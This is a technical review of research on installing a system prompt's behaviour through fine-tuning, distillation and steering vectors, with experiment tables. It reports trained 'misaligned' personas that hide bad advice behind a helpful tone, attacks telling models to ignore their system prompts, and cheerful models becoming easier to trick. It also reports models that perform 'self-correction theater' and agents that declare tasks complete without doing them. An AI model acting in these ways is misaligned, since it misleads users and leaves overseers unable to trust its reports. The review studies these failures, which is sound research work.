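Fine-tuning can change both a linear layer's weight matrix W and its bias b, while standard LoRA changes only W. For an input z, the layer's output changes by m₁ΔWz + m₂Δb, where m₁ and m₂ set the strength of each change. Only the first term depends on the input.

To see when they agree, set m₁ to 1 and write z̄ for the average input. Then

ΔWz = ΔWz̄ + ΔW(z − z̄)

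The first term on the right is a constant vector, and the second varies with the input but averages to zero. A weight change acts like a steering vector when the second term is small, which happens if the inputs are similar or if ΔW responds only to something they have in common.

The three questions from the two-number example show both cases. Suppose that the first number of each input tracks how unsure the model is, and that the second is always 1. Weight change A responds only to the second number and B only to the first:

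A = [0 2; 0 1]  B = [2 0; 1 0]

| Question | Input | Steering vector adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed an obscure film? | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| What is the capital of France? | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Do two rare drugs interact? | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |

A is the steering vector in another form. B reproduces the uneven effect of the cautious prompt, which a constant vector can't do. But B also adds (2, 1) on average, and everything it adds lies along the same line.

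These experiments can't distinguish A from B. Blank and colleagues' student vector is an average, so A and B would give the same one. Wang, Engels and colleagues compared directions but not lengths, so both would pass their test. The evidence is good that fine-tuning often pushes activations along one main direction, but weaker on whether the push is equally strong everywhere.

Whether the change goes into a matrix or a bias hardly matters when the target is the same for every input. Xu and colleagues trained weight changes and vectors with the same SFT objective on ten AxBench concepts, which a model should work into every answer. On Gemma-2-9B, their scores out of 2 were 1.45 for changed weights, 1.52 for LoRA and 1.45 for a vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vector scored highest, at 1.58. Vectors made by averaging activations scored only about 1.0 on both models, so how the vector was obtained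 mattered more than where the change was made.

The word "steering" can also refer to a change that depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports steering that comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. The method computes what to add from each activation, so it can behave like B, and its results provide little evidence about constant vectors.

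### Turning a weight change into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, measured what a model loses in the conversion. They start from a trained LoRA and multiply its weight change by a number s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. At a chosen layer, they calculate how fast the activation h changes as s starts to rise from zero, then average over M inputs:

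v = (1/M) Σ ∂h(x, s)/∂s at s = 0

For a single matrix, the derivative is ΔWz, so the result is ΔWz̄, the constant term from the formula above. For B, the method gives (2, 1) and loses the variation between questions. A whole transformer has a second source of error, because the activations don't change linearly as s goes from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained LoRAs for three styles of answer on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then combined the LoRAs and turned the combination into vectors. The figures are the percentages of answers that showed a requested style, averaged over the models and over requests for one, two or all three styles:

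| Style | Steering vector | Combined LoRAs |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 65.9 | 94.4 |
| Elaborate, archaic language | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| Answering through an analogy | 19.8 | 74.8 |
| Average | 46.4 | 79.9 |

The vectors did better than ones made by the usual averaging of activations, which reached 27.4%, but much worse than the LoRA weights they came from. This is partly because the vectors acted at one layer and the LoRAs at all of them. The difference between styles is more informative. The vectors may have preserved so little of the analogy behaviour because an analogy has to suit the question, whereas bullet points need much the same change to the activations in any answer. But the vectors produced analogies in 42% of cases on one model and under 1% on another, so the style alone doesn't explain the result.

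### Is a prompted teacher really a steered one?

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that students copy the kind of intervention as well as its meaning. They trained copies of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B on numbers generated by teachers that had been either prompted to love an animal or steered towards it. Both kinds of student acquired the preference. In students of steered teachers, the average change closely matched the teacher's steering vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak at any layer.

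The comparison puts the prompted students at a slight disadvantage, because Hadley and Gultepe made their reference vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the change that the system prompt itself caused. A student that had copied the system prompt's effect perfectly might still not match Hadley and Gultepe's vector. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, and it failed to transfer the preference. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the student only needs to learn a vector.

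*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a result in between, in which the students moved in roughly the same direction as the prompted teacher but much less far. Across 30 students with six traits, the constant part of the student's change had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shift caused by the teacher's prompt, and the student moved 26% of the way along that shift.

Nief and colleagues found that the change can also be concentrated at a few tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students with the default system prompt, which contains the name "Qwen". Switching on the LoRA only at the "Qwen" tokens recovered most of the preference, while switching it on at all the other tokens recovered very little. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time with the default prompt and 13% with an empty one.

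When the researchers copied activations from such a student into an untrained model, the preference appeared there too, even at many other token positions. This suggests the student had learned something like a steering vector with a trigger. In the algebra, it would be a weight change like B, but one that responds to the word "Qwen" instead of to uncertainty.

### What about prompts with conditions?

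Most of the traits in these experiments were simple preferences, and the rest were mainly styles that could appear in any answer. None of the experiments tested a prompt that requires different behaviour on different questions, such as "hedge only when you are unsure", so what follows is inference from their results.

A constant vector might still be enough to produce conditional behavior. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger phrase was present and to play safe otherwise. A single vector, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, gave almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector made the last token attend to the trigger and pick up a signal to take risks, which was absent without the trigger. When they restored the original model's attention queries at the last token, the effect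 disappeared.

In the same way, a vector could make a model more responsive to its own signs of uncertainty, but only if the model already represents its uncertainty somewhere that later layers can use. Averaging the effects of a cautious prompt would produce a different vector, one that pushes the model towards hedging on every question.

A model can learn a conditional change like B through fine-tuning or distillation if the training questions include both easy and hard ones. LoRA rank may matter too. Feng and colleagues suggest that the best amount of regularisation depends on how complex the teacher's bias is. If so, a rank-1 LoRA that is ideal for teaching a love of cats could be a poor choice for calibrated uncertainty, because it makes always hedging easier to learn than hedging only when uncertain.

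A developer could check for this by measuring the student's change separately on questions that are easy and hard for the student, then comparing both results with the change the prompt made. A student that had learned the condition would barely change on the question about the capital of France. If it had learned a constant vector instead, it would change about as much on that question as on the one about the obscure film, even if its average change matched the prompt's.

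## Which method reproduces the behaviour best in side-by-side tests?

No known study compares context distillation, SFT and steering using the same system prompt, model and questions. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning based on the same written description of a character, and fine-tuning did best. In three other comparisons, prompting did as well or better on most measures. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the studies' training data and tests.

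### How Open Character Training works

Maiya and colleagues wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. Most of the personas describe a manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three concern values: a "flourishing" assistant that tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, a "loving" one, and a "misaligned" one that hides bad advice behind a helpful tone. The student models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, all already trained as assistants.

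Training has two stages:

1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student answers the same questions without it. DPO trains the student to prefer GLM's answers to its own.
2. The student then gets the constitution in its own system prompt. It writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as letters and diary entries, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers delete the constitution and fine-tune the student on these texts.

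The paper calls the first stage distillation, but the student learns only from GLM's text, not its probabilities. The second stage is SFT on prompted answers. The researchers set β to 0.1, a value at which DPO tends to exaggerate a prompt's effect, but they also added a KL penalty and a small SFT loss, which should limit the exaggeration.

In the prompting baseline, the small model received the same system prompt. For steering, each model responded many times to "please talk about anything", with and without the prompt. The main direction of the difference in activations was then added across the middle three quarters of the layers.

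### Telling the model to drop the persona

The first test used 500 new user prompts, each followed by one of eight instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier, trained on ordinary answers from all the methods, predicted which of the 11 personas each answer belonged to. The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a persona's answers and rarely gives that label to other answers.

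The fine-tuned models had the highest average score, and those that went through both training stages beat those that had only DPO. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering maintained the behaviour much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen.

This is good evidence that training changed the default, but robustness is different from fidelity, since a perfect copy of the prompted model would also drop the persona when a user asked. A model that is sarcastic by default should stay sarcastic when asked to respond as it normally would. But three of the eight instructions ask for a neutral tone or the style of a standard assistant, and a model that stays sarcastic then is not following the instruction. The average combines both kinds of instruction, so some of fine-tuning's lead may come from failures to follow instructions.

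### Continuing from an ordinary answer

In the second test, the original model answered the user's first message in its usual style. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model replied. The earlier answer pulls the model back towards its old default, much as a long conversation might. These are the F1 scores for the second answer:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
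|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helped. Maiya and colleagues speculate that writing about itself teaches the model details of the character that the constitution leaves out. A simpler explanation is that the model had more practice. The DPO examples each contained one question and one answer, while the second stage added 2,000 long conversations and millions of tokens of further training. A control group trained on ordinary conversations in the same persona would help separate these explanations. The test didn't include prompting or steering, so it can't rank them.

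### Coherence

For the third test, GLM 4.5 Air compared pairs of answers and picked the more coherent one, taking the intended persona into account. The researchers kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table shows how often the fully trained model won:

| Opponent | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
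| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's result against prompting is close to a tie, given the standard error of 6.2 points. Maiya and colleagues noticed that, when prompted, Gemma exaggerated its personas less than the other two models did. On Llama, the trained model beat prompting more often than it beat steering, even though the paper's example of a steered answer is a string of capitals and hyphens. Small models may just be bad at acting out a page of character description.

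### Trait preferences and general ability

Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the models prefer. They gave each model a system prompt with two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructed it to adopt one without naming it. GLM then judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. Training on the loving constitution made the three models' characters more similar, raising the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

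They tested general ability on five multiple-choice benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, WinoGrande and HellaSwag cover common sense, ARC Challenge covers school science, and MMLU covers academic and professional subjects. The figures are percentages:

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
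| Flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
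| Flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Misaligned | 35.8 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

Scores fell most with the misaligned persona, by 17 points on ARC Challenge and 13 on MMLU for Llama. Its constitution was written to produce plausible but misleading answers, so a wrong answer may reflect the persona rather than lost knowledge. Maiya and colleagues regard the other changes as minor, but Qwen also lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both benign personas, well beyond the standard error of 1.2. They didn't run these benchmarks on prompted or steered models, so we can't tell from the table which method does the least damage.

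### Was it a fair contest?

GLM, a larger model, wrote the first-stage training answers for the fine-tuned models, while the prompted baseline relied on the small model's own grasp of the constitution. The comparison therefore partly reflects the difference in how well a large model and a small model play the role. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers could have used the small model's own prompted answers in the first stage, or compared the fine-tuned model with a prompted GLM.

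Steering was also at a disadvantage, because the vectors came from answers to a single vague request and the researchers set the coefficients by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They reasonably count this tuning as a drawback of steering, but a better search for coefficients might have improved the poor result on Qwen.

GLM was also both teacher and judge, and a judge may favour text that resembles its own. The second stage trained on text the student had written, yet GLM preferred the fully trained models to the DPO-only models in 75% to 88% of comparisons, which suggests that this bias doesn't fully explain its preferences. The classifier may reward caricature, because it measures how recognisable a persona is.

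### Emotions and personality traits

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tried to give four models emotions and personality traits through prompts, vectors, SFT and DPO. For emotions, GPT-4o labelled the feeling in each open-ended answer, and a separate multiple-choice question asked the model what it felt. These are representative results for Llama-3.1-8B:

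| Method | Open-ended answers with the target emotion | Correct self-reports | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, instructions only | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Averaged vector, two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Strong vector, all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
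| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting with examples was the best method overall. A strong vector produced the emotion more often but made the text barely readable. Vectors gave finer control, since the emotion grew steadily with the coefficient, whereas asking for a slight or an intense emotion changed the prompted answers much less. Human raters put the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did.

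DPO came last here, although it was the first stage of the best-performing method in *Open Character Training*. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained DPO on user-written text labelled by emotion, and SFT on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. Neither model was trained on a prompted assistant's answers, so the study provides little evidence about how well fine-tuning copies a prompt. The DPO runs were also unstable. Maiya and colleagues used extra losses that may have reduced this problem.

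For extraversion, the ranking depended on the test. SFT and DPO did well on a personality questionnaire but poorly when the model had to respond to situations or when a classifier judged personality from its writing. A steering vector added to a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on those two harder tests. The prompt with examples pushed nearly every situational answer to the maximum score of 5, which increases extraversion but is unrealistic, because an outgoing person's behaviour would still vary from one situation to another.

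Changing the emotion also changed behaviour that had no obvious connection to it. Models given a joyful disposition, by either a vector or a prompt, were easier to trick into answering harmful requests. Models given an angry one used more toxic language but were somewhat better at protecting private information. A developer who reproduces the effect of a cheerful prompt may therefore also reproduce its safety problems.

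### Fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They list fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it. Each prompt told the model who it was, and each vector came from contrasting prompts at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
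|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting rules, the fifth type, gave mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing but did worse than prompting for capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. The scores fit that conclusion, which would be encouraging for a disposition such as admitting uncertainty. However, steered answers averaged only 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted ones. An answer can score highly for a trait while failing to address the question, and some of steering's apparent success may come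 from these poor answers. Hallucination was among the behaviours that gained most from steering, and a judge could easily mistake an incoherent or off-topic answer for a hallucinating one.

The weak results may also understate what steering can do. The researchers used one layer throughout and tested coefficients up to 20, far above the point where answers began to degrade. They also found that vectors built from more examples tolerated larger coefficients.

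### Concepts that belong in every answer

AxBench, the concept benchmark used earlier to compare steering methods, tests a narrower skill. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used 500 concepts, such as terms related to apple trees, but tested full fine-tuning on only 20 of them. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, extended the comparison to larger models, using 100 concepts for the two largest. They trained vectors and LoRAs on the same answers, written by GPT-4o-mini. One version used the ordinary SFT loss, and the other used a preference loss that rewards an answer with the concept over one without it. As before, scores are out of 2:

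| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, SFT loss | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, preference loss | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, SFT loss | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, preference loss | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

Prompting scored highest on the three larger models. LoRA beat the vectors on the smallest model but lost to them on the others. This is odd because a LoRA can do most of what a vector can. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search for training settings might have improved LoRA's results. In Xu and colleagues' test on ten AxBench concepts, described earlier, LoRA and vectors scored about the same on the 9-billion-parameter model, which supports this explanation.

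Tuning also affects other methods. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and a developer can use one feature's direction as a steering vector. These vectors did badly in the original benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's score by selecting and labelling the features more carefully. Prompting had led on the small models, but Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific steering scored higher on both Gemma-2 models.

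### Why the rankings differ

The type of test can reverse the order of the methods within a single study. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tried to keep concepts out of answers, either with a system prompt or by applying a vector in reverse. In one test, users' requests invited the concept. In another, which used 20 formatting and content rules, users told the model to ignore its system prompt. Higher scores mean better suppression:

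| Test | Model | System prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request invites the concept | Gemma-3-12B | 1.297 | 1.035 |
| Request invites the concept | Gemma-3-27B | 1.258 | 1.031 |
| User attacks the system prompt | Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| User attacks the system prompt | Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The two tests used different concepts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the order of the methods is clear in each. Prompting looks strong in AxBench and weak in *Open Character Training*, partly because users in the latter told the model to drop its persona. Prompting's disadvantage there may be smaller on current models, which usually follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it.

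The type of behaviour also matters. Bas and Novak's steering scores differed by 39 points between personality traits and public figures, while their prompting scores hardly differed. The choice of model matters particularly for steering, as the failure on Qwen shows. For fine-tuning, the source of the training answers seems to matter most, with the best results where a prompted model wrote them. This case is closest to making a prompt permanent, but the evidence comes from one study that used a larger model as the teacher.

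None of these studies measures fidelity directly, because they score only whether an answer shows a trait. A direct test would train the student models on one prompted model's answers and probabilities, extract the steering vector from the same answers, and compare each resulting model with the prompted model on new questions.

### Distilling a prompt into a steering adapter

*DIAL* (2026) combines two of the methods by using distillation to train a steering adapter, a small network that edits the activations at one layer. The teacher is the same model with an instruction in its prompt, and a number α sets how strongly the instruction should apply. At each token, the target is

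p_α ∝ p(without instruction)^(1−α) × p(with instruction)^α

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary prompted model. In the film example, the model hedges with probability 0.1 without the prompt and 0.7 with it. Setting α to 0.5 gives a target of 0.34, and setting it to 2 gives 0.98. DPO with β = 0.5 also gave 0.98, because the two formulas match when α = 1/β. DPO sets the amount of exaggeration during training, whereas a developer using *DIAL* can choose it afterwards.

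The adapter trains on the steered model's own text, at values of α from 0.5 to 2. Of the three losses the researchers compared, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, worked best. Reverse KL did slightly worse, and forward KL did substantially worse. In tests on several model families, the target concept became steadily more prominent as α rose. Gemma-2-9B kept 96% to 99% of its normal speed.

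One adapter can handle many instructions because it takes each one as text input. The developer can therefore change the instruction without retraining, but has to keep both the instruction and the adapter, and the model's own weights don't change.

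## When does training install nothing, or only the manner of the behaviour?

The comparisons so far mostly measure how much of a behaviour each method installs, but training can also fail more completely. Sometimes the student learns nothing because its training never contains an example of the behaviour to reinforce. In other cases it learns only how the behaviour sounds. For example, it may pick up the phrases of someone checking their work without getting better at finding mistakes.

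### A name the student never produced

In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to give a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model a new name. A one-paragraph prompt told the model that it was EdgeRunner AI, a military assistant, and that it should say so when asked. The teacher was the same model with this prompt, and the student trained on its own answers, as in on-policy context distillation. No saved version of the student gave the new name without the prompt.

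The loss was a form of reverse KL that uses only the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote. If the student writes "I am Nemotron", the teacher's low probability for "Nemotron" makes the student less likely to write that name. But nothing in the answer raises the probability of "EdgeRunner", so the lost probability can go to other phrases, such as "an AI assistant".

As in the earlier hedging example, forward KL over the whole vocabulary would push up the probability of the missing name much more strongly. It might therefore have worked on the student's own text, but the researchers didn't try it.

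They changed the sampling instead. In guided sampling, the student writes some of its training answers with the paragraph in its prompt, so the new name appears in them. The software then removes the paragraph before computing the student's probabilities, while the teacher keeps it. The student learns to make those answers likely without the prompt. With half of the answers guided, these were the highest rates at which any saved version gave the new name:

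| Training | Paragraph in the system prompt | Paragraph in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Guided sampling | 56% | 67% |
| Guided sampling with a mask | 58% | 54% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 52% | 56% |

Each rate comes from at most 60 answers, so gaps of several points may be due to chance. Guiding one answer in eight was also enough to install the name. Guiding all of them didn't help further and lowered the model's mathematics scores.

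Ordinary context distillation and SFT avoid this problem because they train on the prompted teacher's text, which already contains the behaviour. The problem also matters less for a behaviour that the model sometimes shows anyway. If a student hedges in one answer out of ten, on-policy training has plenty of examples to reinforce, but a student that is never sarcastic may need guided sampling to become so.

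### Which tokens carry the prompt's effect?

The mask in the table restricts training to tokens that the prompt made more likely. For each token yₜ, Lazaridis and colleagues compute an evidence score from the teacher's probabilities with and without the prompt c:

eₜ = ln p(yₜ | c, x, y₍<t₎; θ₀) − ln p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; θ₀)

These made-up probabilities show how it works:

| Token | With the prompt | Without it | Evidence score |
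|---|---|---|---|
| "EdgeRunner" | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 13.7 |
| "am" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "Nemotron" | 0.01 | 0.8 | −4.4 |

The mask keeps tokens with a positive score, here only "EdgeRunner", and drops the rest from the loss. To find out which tokens were responsible for the new name, the researchers also trained on tokens with negative scores and on tokens with scores near zero. Training on positive tokens produced the new name in 50% of answers. The students trained on the other two groups never gave that name, and in most answers they still called themselves Nemotron or an AI assistant.

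The result is less precise than it sounds, because about 65% of all tokens had positive scores. Guided sampling also worked about as well without the mask, or better, so the mask is more useful for studying what a prompt does than for installing its effect. The experiments cover one small model, often with a single training run. A name is also closer to a fact than to a disposition.

The mask did harm when the hidden context was a worked solution to each math training problem. The model's accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 53% to 39% at best. Many of the high-scoring tokens gave away the answer or committed to it early, and learning to write them doesn't help with a new problem.

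### A rule for every question, or the answer to one

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, found that the success of on-policy self-distillation depends largely on whether the hidden context is the same for every input. It succeeded when the context was a shared rule, such as a system prompt or a style preference, but failed in their mathematics tests, where each problem came with its own hidden information. The paper's project page reports that the model absorbed system prompts with no loss of accuracy.

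The explanation is that the student has to compromise between teachers who know different things. Take three problems that look alike to the student, with the answers 4, 7 and 9. A teacher that has seen the answer gives it a probability of 0.97. It gives 0.01 to each of the other two answers and 0.01 to "Let me work it out", since it has nothing left to work out. If the student can't tell which problem it faces, the distribution with the lowest average reverse KL is the geometric mean of the n teachers' distributions:

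p(y) ∝ [ q₁(y) × q₂(y) × … × qₙ(y) ]^(1/n)

With these three teachers, the student gives each answer a probability of 0.31 and "Let me work it out" a probability of 0.07. It has learned to answer at once, as its teachers do, but its immediate answers are right only one time in three. Forward KL instead gives the student the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, so it works the problem out only 1% of the time.

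When every teacher has the same system prompt, the hidden text doesn't vary, so training has no differences to average away. The teacher's behaviour then depends only on the question, which the student can see.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) takes a more general criterion from robotics, which is that information hidden from the student is safe for the teacher to use if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have later. For example, a driving system that sees only camera images can learn from one that knows the exact position of every car, because the images show where the cars are.

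There is also evidence that self-distillation can work in mathematics. In the method's founding paper, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME25, a gain of only about two problems. Later work measured relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length. Where there are gains, the student may be learning something that the solutions have in common. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher solutions written by a stronger model and found that it hardly mattered whether they were correct, so the student can't have gained much from the specific answers.

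Real system prompts often mix shared rules with changing information, such as today's date or details about the user. A developer should distil the rules and leave the changing information in the prompt.

The uncertainty prompt's rule is the same for teacher and student, but following it requires knowing how likely an answer is to be right. If the teacher is a copy of the student, both have the same knowledge. A larger teacher hedges where its own knowledge is lacking, which may not be where the student's is lacking. Those hedges are partly arbitrary to the student, so the easiest thing for it to learn is their wording.

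### Small models that sounded careful

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to feedback. Several larger models wrote the training answers in stages. One added warmth, another rigour and a third criticism, and a final stage combined the results. The first student model was Qwen3-0.6B, trained with LoRA on 1,085 of these examples.

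At first the method seemed to work very well. The student's score rose by 15.3 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and by 33.9 points on a test of how well it handled uncertainty. Sadasivan had drafted a paper around these gains, but checked them again before releasing it:

| Test of Qwen3-0.6B | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, answers cut off at 512 tokens | 14.6% | 29.9% |
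| HumanEval, answers cut off at 1,024 tokens | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty, judged identically (out of 25) | 12.39 | 12.07 |
| Recovery after being told that its first answer was wrong | 10.5% | 7.5% |

In the first HumanEval test, the short limit must mainly have been cutting off the original model, because doubling it more than doubled that model's score and hardly changed the trained model's. Sadasivan instead attributes the first result to the long reasoning that the trained model put before its code. The new 8-point loss is only 13 problems, so its size is uncertain, but the earlier gain has clearly gone.

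The apparent improvement in handling uncertainty came from unequal judging. The judge, another language model, counted hedging phrases in the trained model's answers as evidence of good calibration, whether or not they were in the right places. Sadasivan calls the result of the recovery test "self-correction theater", because the trained model used phrases such as "let me reconsider" but corrected itself less often than before training.

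Larger students did no better. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a programming test fell from 83.5% to 67.7%, partly because 89% of the training answers were essays rather than code. Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.3 billion effective parameters, trained on questions about French cooking. Its answers contained 45% of the facts on a checklist before training and 38% afterwards, although the training answers had the facts right. Those answers all had a warm opening, headings and a teaching tone, but each covered different facts. Sadasivan argues that training therefore strengthened the style at the expense of the content.

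The study covers five small models, but only these three were fine-tuned. On the other two, and also on Gemma, Sadasivan tried methods that don't change the weights. One method weakened the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that seemed most related to a disposition. None of the five attempts changed the disposition cleanly without harming the answers.

This is a useful warning, but it comes from one author and covers models of up to 2.3 billion effective parameters. The training answers came from other models, and no small model was trained on its own prompted answers, so the work doesn't test copying a prompt. Larger students did acquire personas in *Open Character Training*, although they too learned partly from a bigger model.

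Self-correction can be shallow in larger models too. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, then steering it off topic while it answered. The model tried again more often as the share of these examples in the training data rose, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed. The steering continued during the new attempts, which may have limited their quality.

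*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that explicitly training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to check solutions made it substantially better at finding and correcting errors, so small size alone doesn't explain Sadasivan's failure. Training a model to judge solutions rewards it for finding errors, whereas training it to imitate careful answers mostly rewards it for using the right phrases.

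### Agents that acted as if they knew

An agent that copies confidence without knowledge can do more damage than a chatbot, because it acts on its conclusions. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes code to operate simulated apps. For each training task, a larger model wrote a few lines of instructions. The teacher was the agent with those instructions in its prompt, and the student learned on-policy to match the teacher without seeing the instructions.

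In one task, the instructed agent fetched a user's music recommendations, counted how often each artist appeared and submitted the most frequent one. The trained student, without instructions, also logged in, ran one block of code and submitted an answer. But it looked up playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned. The same behaviour appeared on tasks outside the training set.

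These are the percentages of ordinary test tasks that the agents completed, with no instructions in the prompt:

| Model | Untrained | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with instructed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.4 | 3.9 | 13.2 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 7.7 | 30.8 | 31.6 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 14.6 | 0.7 | 33.9 | 38.6 |

Self-distillation left every model worse than before training. The last column shows Su and colleagues' proposed remedy. When an agent fails most of its attempts at a task, it tries again with the instructions in its prompt, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that succeed. The instructions stay in the prompt during these updates, so the agent never has to imitate knowledge it lacks. Its performance without the instructions still improves, apparently because they determine only a few steps of a successful attempt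 and the other steps are useful without them.

The result suggests a danger in distilling prompts that ask for decisiveness. If the teacher is decisive because its context includes other information, such as a customer's records, the student may learn to be decisive when it has no records to consult. The hidden instructions here were specific to each task, though, so the result doesn't show that distilling a shared system prompt will fail in agents. The proposed remedy is hard to apply to dispositions because it needs an automatic test of success, and there is no simple one for candour.

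### Checks before and after training

By sampling the model without the prompt, a developer can often predict when on-policy training will install nothing. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 300 answers, its true rate is probably below 1%, and the training data may need to include prompted answers. During training, it helps to track the probability that the student gives to the prompted teacher's answers. If the probability of a new name rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the student is learning, even though the name will still be missing from a short test.

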